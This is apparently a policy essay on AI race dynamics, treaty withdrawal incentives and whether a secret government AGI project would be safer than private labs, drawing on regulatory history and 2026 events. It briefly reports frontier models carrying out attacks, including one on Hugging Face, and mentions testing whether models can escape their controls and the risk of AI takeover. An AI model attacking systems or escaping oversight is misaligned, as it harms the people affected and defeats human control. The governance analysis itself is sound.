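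Tan's result is worse when each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a state puts the risk at 2% if it builds the system and 10% if its rival does. Building it first seems to prevent 80 units of expected harm. If the state's own risk is actually 10% as well, building first prevents none. Misjudgment and race pressure reinforce each other here because the error makes racing look like a duty. The people who fear catastrophe most may feel that duty most strongly. Jacob Coxon described something similar when he resigned from Anthropic, saying that staff there were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

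In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can change speed or pause at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back in equilibrium even without a government to make them, and in between either outcome is possible. For example, if racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advances half as fast as AI does in a race, two evenly matched firms would do better by keeping pace with safety research once racing carried the equivalent of a 5% yearly chance of disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds, and a secret sprint would be an extreme case of this.

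Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because their models make different assumptions about what holding back achieves. In Tan's model, a state that waits cannot reduce the danger because its rival will deploy anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leading firm that pauses gives safety research time to catch up. A treaty is an attempt to put states in a situation like that firm's, where holding back reduces the danger.

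### Why a real danger may not keep a state in a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. If a member state considered leaving the treaty to start a sprint, the risk of an accident could deter it, but only to the extent that its leaders believed in the risk.

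In the example from the start of the argument, speed is worth 50 units, a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, and the true risk is 10%, twice the 5% limit. If leaders accept the program's estimate of 2%, they expect 20 units of harm instead of 100, so leaving the treaty appears to gain them 30 units when it really loses them 50. The risk therefore doesn't deter them, though it would keep a well-informed state in the treaty.

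Other members could make up the difference with penalties, but these would have to be larger the less the leaders believed in the risk:

| Risk the leaders believe in | Expected harm they see | Apparent value of leaving | Penalty needed to keep them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | −50 | None |
| 4% | 40 | 10 | More than 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 | More than 30 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49 | More than 49 |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the same point with a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By its formulas, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause can hold once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the states believed the risk was 3%, and nothing else changed, that ratio would have to be about 12. Roussel and colleagues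 stress that states act on the harm they perceive, but they leave for later work the case where the two sides hold different beliefs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also suggests that breaking an agreement can become more tempting when the estimated chance of doom is low.

A state that sees the full 10% risk may still knowingly choose to leave the treaty. In a student debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one side argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk. In the example, that is equivalent to valuing speed at more than 100, and leaving is correct if speed is worth that much.

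Suspicion of cheating has a similar effect. The extra risk a state creates by leaving should deter it, but that extra risk is smaller if others are already racing in secret. If leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they leave and 4% even if they stay, leaving adds only 6 percentage points, or 60 units of harm. That is still enough to keep them in. If they also slightly underestimate the risk of leaving, at 8% instead of 10%, it adds only 40 units, and they leave. Neither belief would have been enough without the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on one another.

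### Where the leaders get their estimate

Most of the people best placed to estimate the risk of a sprint would also be people who want to run it. If several states consider leaving the treaty, the one whose program produces the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to leave first.

Suppose the leaders initially think the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Their average estimate is 6%, so they should stay in the treaty. The program then reports 2%. If it would always report 2% when the risk was 2%, but would also do so nine times out of ten when the risk was 10%, the report should lower their estimate only to about 5.8%, and they should still stay. If they take the report at face value, they put the risk at 2% and leave.

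Other states would have to respond to a danger that the departing state denied. That state could easily dismiss their warnings, because rivals have an obvious interest in persuading it to stay behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so even honest experts might not settle the matter. If the other states responded with their own sprints, they would appear to confirm the departing state's fears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this reaction as one reason that racing may be against a state's own interest.

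Rewards might work better than threats, because they do not require the departing state to change its mind about the danger. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the example, a reward worth more than 30 would be enough. But offering rewards could encourage states to threaten to leave just to get them.

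If all members gathered evidence together before anyone left the treaty, their estimates of the risk could move closer. Abraham and colleagues argue that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the risks and ways to exchange information and verify each other's commitments. The evidence might not have to be overwhelming. To move leaders from an estimate of 2% to the 5% limit, the evidence would have to be only about 2.6 times as likely if a sprint would end in catastrophe as if it would not. Leaders who began at 0.1% would need evidence about 20 times stronger.

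Treaty members could run the same tests on the same models, report incidents to one another, and write down beforehand which results would change their minds. They would have to start early, because a state that had begun a secret sprint would have good reason to stop sharing. They should probably share evidence about danger more freely than evidence about who is ahead, because knowing who is ahead can intensify a close race. But the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate, because a test of whether a model can escape its controls also reveals how capable it is. Joint testing might also show that the risk was low, which would weaken the treaty but would be a legitimate reason to reconsider it.

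### Whether outside leaders would be more cautious

Political leaders might not accept the program's estimate. They answer to people who would suffer from an accident, and many of those people are worried. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning it. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading AI companies to agree on a slower pace that third parties could verify. Axios writes that staff may treat a 10% risk as a way of expressing uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board an airplane with those odds. In the example, the treaty would hold if a president heard 2% from the program but assumed the risk was 8%.

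This is a good reason not to assume that risk estimates always become less accurate as they move up to leaders. At NASA, though, managers' estimates of the shuttle's risk were far lower than their engineers'. The cautious politicians in 2026 were also mostly legislators, who would not run a sprint, and they were reacting to public information. When Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' petition, his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) cited the companies' own warnings and the recent attacks by their models. If the program were secret, he would not see most such warnings.

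Outsiders' caution would therefore protect a treaty only if they learned of the plan to leave and had some power over it. A treaty could help by requiring several months' notice of withdrawal, and a member state's own law could require its legislature to approve the exit after seeing the jointly gathered evidence.

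## Would a government project be worse than a private lab?

A state that left an AI treaty in order to race could leave the work to private companies, which already build the most capable models. But those companies have rivals, deadlines and overconfident managers too. A secret state project might therefore be safer than relying on them, even if it would underweight the risk of a catastrophe.

Nobody can compare the two directly, because no such government project is publicly known. The closest evidence comes from older hazards that both governments and companies manage, such as air pollution, drinking water and nuclear power.

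### Which owners break safety rules more often

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares American public and private owners that do the same job under the same law. The clean air data cover about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons control for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

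| Outcome | Public owners compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air rule during a year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious clean air violation during a year | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Formal penalty after a drinking water violation | Slightly less likely, but this could be chance |

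The largest gap was in testing and reporting. A polluted river can cause a health violation, but when a utility fails to take its samples, usually only its own management is at fault. The leaders of a sprint would also depend on testing and reporting to learn about danger.

Konisky and Teodoro think the reasons are mostly political. A public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for repairs, while a company can often raise its prices to cover them. A fine on a public agency takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator could threaten to close the Navy. Agencies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, and Congress then gave it an exemption.

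Anyone who judged owners by their fines would miss the difference. If public plants are 20% more likely to commit a serious clean air violation, and regulators are 20% less likely to fine them for it, their chance of a fine is roughly

1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

times that of private plants. The two groups would look equally careful.

These results are only a rough guide to a national AI project. The gaps are small in absolute terms, since only about 5% of the plants and hospitals had a serious violation in a given year. Most of the public owners were local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. When the comparison included every type of large polluter, the clean air difference was no longer statistically significant.

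Nuclear power offers some evidence that profit and safety can go together. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes over the same years at those the utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer malfunctions that disrupted their power, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an accident that shuts down a reactor would cost them a lot of profit.

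Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in this research. They found a much smaller effect on malfunctions, and it was not significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, but neither side found that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

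The study also does not compare public with private ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities, so both groups of owners were private. The change was in whether an owner lost money when a reactor stood idle.

Hausman emphasizes that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe reactor. AI companies have no such regulator, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was voluntary. A company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. At a 1% risk, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $10 billion. They would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent five times that much expected harm.

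### The weapons plants that regulated themselves

A secret sprint would resemble nuclear weapons plants more than a city waterworks. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both built the weapons and set the safety rules. Congress then gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but left safety at most weapons plants to the agency that ran them, which soon became part of the Energy Department. The department wrote its own rules, judged whether its plants followed them, and relied heavily on contractors to report problems while also needing them to keep producing.

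In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an independent examiner of these plants. Its experts can enter classified sites and recommend changes, and the energy secretary has to respond. But the board cannot fine or close a plant. Congress also created it more than 40 years after the first bomb, and a sprint could be over long before a similar board existed.

The next year, it became clear how much the department had missed or tolerated. On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of bombs, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

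The government eventually policed its own secret plant, but it needed another agency, a judge's warrant and a law that applied to the plant. The Energy Department had argued that hazardous waste law did not cover its weapons work, until a court ruled against it in 1984. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress then changed the law to waive that immunity for hazardous waste violations.

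Rocky Flats is a notorious case, so it does not show how secret programs typically run. Rickover's reactors had a far better record under the same government. But Rickover's ships had reviewers outside his office, which the weapons plants lacked for most of their history.

### Six differences between a lab and a secret project

| | Private lab in 2026 | Secret state project | Which is probably safer |
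|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Races companies at home and abroad | Races foreign rivals, with national security at stake | Unclear |
| Outside checks | Faces state laws, courts, journalists and outside evaluators | Faces whatever cleared reviewers the government allows | Lab |
| Information security | Struggles to keep out foreign spies | Has the government's best protection, but is a bigger target | State project |
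| Liability | Can lose up to the value of the company | Is immune unless Congress agrees otherwise | Lab |
| Staff freedom | Staff can resign and usually say why | Staff who explain why they left may be committing a crime | Lab |
| Power to slow down | Can stop itself but not its rivals | Can stop every developer in the country | State project, if leaders use the power |

The rows do not matter equally, so counting them would be misleading. If a state project actually used its power to stop every other developer, that could outweigh the lab's advantages.

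A single project would end the race among American companies, but Forethought doubts that this would help as much as it seems. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could ease a race among several companies. Companies also sometimes compete to be safer. They have incentives to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A secret project with no domestic competitors would have neither incentive.

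The remaining race might also become more hostile. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, replacing five teams with two states that have twice as much enmity, and so see each other's victory as a disaster, still lowers the chance of disaster. It falls from 20% to zero if nobody knows how capable any team is, from 44% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 45% to 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. States spy on each other, so the smaller improvements are probably more realistic.

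Information security is the state's clearest advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. Theft can make accidents more likely because the thief may run the model with weaker safeguards, and because it shrinks the lead that would allow the developer to pause. But Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It also points out that the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without taking them over.

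### Which legal checks would reach a classified program

Legal checks on AI companies grew quickly in 2026. Since January, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

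The penalties in these laws are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

Federal and state lawyers are also using older laws. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

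Almost none of this would apply to a classified federal project. States cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, so the three state laws would probably not cover it. The trade commission protects consumers, and the project would have none. A suit like California's would need a plaintiff who knew that the project had caused the harm, a law that allowed the suit, and a judge who could see the evidence.

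The last requirement is a serious obstacle. After a military plane crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government could withhold it to protect military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

Congress could close much of this gap by explicitly applying safety laws to the project, as it did with hazardous waste. But it would have to act before the project started, or at least know that the project existed.

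### How the government handles the AI it already buys

The way the government supervises its use of commercial AI gives some idea of how it would supervise AI it built itself. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested advanced models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the new policy brings testing inside the national security agencies. It also makes commanders and agency leaders, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how they use AI.

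Vinh Nguyen, who led responsible AI work at the National Security Agency, sees this as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards. The agencies would test a system before using it, monitor it, and be able to cut it off if it went wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the policy continues more of Biden's approach than it changes, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. Both want Congress involved.

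In-house testers can know things outsiders cannot, such as how soldiers will use a model, but they work for the organizations that want to use it. The armed services had similar control over safety reviews of their nuclear weapons, and Hegseth had already named testing as an obstacle to speed in his January memo.

NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable for a commander who cannot have a weapon stop working in battle. But a developer that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government before shutting the system down or making a material change to fix it, and officials might know less about the fault than the developer while depending more on the system. It would help if the government and the developer agreed in advance on what would justify an emergency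 shutdown.

The clause followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using it for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI.

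The dispute was about misuse rather than accidents, but it shows a check that government ownership of the developer would remove. Anthropic could refuse, accept the consequences and stay in business. Staff of a state project could object or resign, but the project would keep the model. The new contract rule gives other companies more to lose by refusing, so this check may already be weaker.

Giving up a useful model can be hard even for the person in charge. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in a major attack on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them. The announcement did not necessarily call for an immediate shutdown, so the forces may not have disobeyed it. But a sprint's leaders might learn that a model is dangerous only after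 other agencies have come to depend on it.

An intelligence error that year came closer to causing a disaster. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American intelligence indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops prepared to board, and military planes were in the air. Then an analyst at a special operations command found that a colleague had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

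A person caught the error in time, as people did during the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980. How reassuring that is depends on whether the analyst was making a required check or happened to look, which CNN does not explain. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, which makes it harder for offices to learn from one another's mistakes. The public learned about the incident months later, through a leak.

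A company's analyst could have made the same mistake, which did not involve a loss of control, but the government had the power to act on it with armed force. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to check its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him in reporting another failure, in which the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school.

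### Four views on ownership

Researchers at Forethought make the most cautious case against a single Western project. They think nobody should be confident either way, but that centralizing is probably bad on balance. They worry mainly that a small group might use such a project to seize permanent control, since it would be closely tied to the government and face fewer rivals able to expose wrongdoing. They do not expect centralizing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much, partly because it would probably push China to speed up.

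That argument is mostly about deliberate abuse, but the lack of rivals also matters for accidents. An outside expert who could expose a plot could also expose a bad safety argument. Forethought adds that a company facing competitors has to share its products to survive, while a single project could promise openness and later go back on the promise.

Ackerman argues for nationalization because he does not trust the people who own the companies. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He presents these thresholds as permission to cause any harm below them. That seems unfair, since a rule about when to block a model does not make smaller harms legal. He is more persuasive when he complains that the public cannot see inside the labs.

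But a secret state project would be harder for outsiders to inspect than a company. Ackerman's complaint therefore supports public ownership only if the public could inspect the project, and it counts against a secret sprint.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization, in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and administration officials have reportedly talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking stakes. Thierer thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, which would stifle competition. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

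His argument is about innovation, and slower innovation might make a catastrophe less likely. But he could add that partial ownership creates a safety problem, because a government that owns half of a company loses money whenever it stops that company from training or releasing a model. Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that regulators are more lenient with facilities that governments own.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI in one or more companies whose shares people worldwide could buy. Foreign governments, including rivals, could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the company. Some data centers might be in other countries to make seizure harder.

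Foreign ownership of a private lab could reduce accident risk by giving rivals less reason to race. If a Chinese fund owned a large share of an American company, China would profit from the company's success. Foreign owners might also press the company to consider harm to people abroad. Bostrom notes that a project owned by the United States would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership.

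The proposal has limits, though. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and most people who would suffer from a catastrophe would own few shares or none. Votes could also be very unequal. To illustrate, Bostrom imagines some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each, their owners would have about 91% of all votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but founders would have a strong interest in keeping theirs.

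### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run an AGI project. She asks how to make one safer, and proposes seven features.

| Feature | What it would do | How haste would affect it | How secrecy would affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Send warnings about dangerous abilities to leaders, auditors and risk monitors | Reports could arrive faster than leaders read them | Reports inside the project would still work, but whistleblowers would have few places to go |
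| Pause rules | Stop work at set thresholds or in an emergency | Leaders would want to raise the thresholds | Outsiders would not know if leaders ignored them |
| Expert board | Approve or refuse new training runs and permissions | Members would have little time for each decision | Leaders could limit who qualifies to serve |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Staff might reuse old estimates | Nobody outside could check the estimates |
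| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises | It would matter more | It would gain access to intelligence |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that states obey an AI agreement | Leaders might see it as a distraction | Foreign partners could not easily take part |
| Plan for automated research | Limit how much AI may speed up research without oversight | It would restrict the project's main source of speed | Outsiders could not judge the limits |

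The reporting system seems the easiest to keep. Staff would report every few months, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever the project increased its effective compute by a set multiple. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well developers use it. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, while Anthropic's used a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. If a project increased effective compute 64-fold, the first rule would require six rounds of tests, the second three and the third two. The leaders of a sprint would be tempted to choose the largest multiple.

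Hastings-Woodhouse also wants reports to start well before a model reaches the level that would stop the work. That is a good way to limit the effect of haste, because leaders would have time to prepare for a pause instead of learning of it just before they finished. She would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring them to prove a "substantial and specific danger". In a classified project, someone outside the chain of command would still need permission to hear them.

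Her risk monitors would be separate from the risk managers and would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. This would make it harder for leaders to leave the danger vague. But the monitors would still work for the project. The Energy Department also had people responsible for safety at the weapons plants, but it took an outside agency to raid Rocky Flats.

The geopolitics division would be the hardest part of the project for a private lab to copy, because it depends on intelligence about rivals. It would plan for events such as theft of the model's weights, a military threat, or the discovery that the project could not continue safely. If a rival was far behind, the division could also show this and correct an exaggerated belief in the value of speed. But intelligence agencies can also exaggerate a rival's progress, and the project's leaders would have reason to welcome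 the exaggeration. The division should therefore report to people who do not benefit from a larger program.

Haste would conflict most directly with the plan for automated research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants oversight to grow as AI speeds up the work. If AI doubled the number of experiments and each needed the same amount of human checking, the project would need twice as many checkers. They would all need security clearances, so the project could not hire them quickly and would have to slow the experiments or check less of each one.

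The verification project might be the most valuable of the seven, even though it wouldn't directly make a model safer. If it worked, states could agree to slow down without having to trust each other.

Most of these features depend on the board, because somebody has to enforce the pause rules and research limits when the project's leaders object. A board that could only advise would be like the one Congress created for the weapons plants.

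### Companies working under state secrecy

A sprint might combine a government project with private labs. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI wanted the government to contract with private companies. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines an even looser arrangement, in which officials visit each leading lab, ask to follow its progress and mention the laws on exporting military technology. They take formal control only when AGI seems close. The post's author admits having no expertise in law or government, but the scenario is plausible because it would need no new agency or vote in Congress.

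Rocky Flats was a hybrid of this kind, and it suggests how badly such an arrangement can go. Rockwell had production targets to meet, the government kept much of the work secret, and the Energy Department was both Rockwell's customer and its safety regulator. The arrangement did leave one useful legal check, since prosecutors could charge the company but not the department.

An AI company under a secret contract might still face competition but lose outside scrutiny. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to use several competing suppliers so that they don't depend on one company that might refuse to cooperate. But if the suppliers were racing for the same classified contract, each would have a reason to cut safety work, and journalists and customers would not see the results. Contractors might also ask the government to cover their losses from accidents, and that coverage would remove their financial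 reason for caution.

In a better hybrid, the government would protect the companies from spies and tell them what it knew about foreign rivals, but leave safety regulation to an agency that did not buy their models. The companies could still be sued, and they would publish their incidents, leaving out details that could help an attacker. This would keep much of the state's advantage in security without most of the secrecy. No one could stop every developer at once unless Congress gave the regulator that power.

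### When each would be safer

Much depends on whether a state project would replace the private labs or join them. Suppose five labs each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

A state project that replaced all five labs would be safer as long as its own risk was below 14%, even if it was four times as dangerous as any single lab. But if the labs kept working and the project added a 5% risk, the total would rise to about 18%. The labs use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. If they all shared the same flaws, the total would be only 3%, and a state project would have to be at least as safe as one lab to avoid raising the risk.

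Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might be able to stop domestic competitors by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. By taking priority over the supply of advanced chips, the government could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, and it would not stop foreign developers.

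A state project would therefore be most likely to be safer than a private lab if it replaced the domestic labs, used its lead to slow down, and answered to an outside regulator that could stop it. Congress and the public would need to know that the project existed, so it would not be fully secret.

Private labs would be safer than they are now if a regulator could close them, as it can close a reactor, and if owners had to insure against more of the harm they might cause. They also need to expect to stay in business. Hausman warns that the owner of a reactor about to close may skip repairs, because no later profits depend on them. A lab that expects a rival to overtake it, or the government to seize it, could neglect safety for the same reason. Serious talk of nationalization might make the labs less careful even if the government never acted on it.

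On present evidence, a secret, hurried government project would probably be more likely to cause a catastrophic accident than any one of today's leading labs. It would still face pressure to race, but without most of the laws, critics and departing employees that now expose mistakes. The main uncertainty is how well those checks work, since most of the new laws have only just taken effect and the companies still decide for themselves whether to stop.
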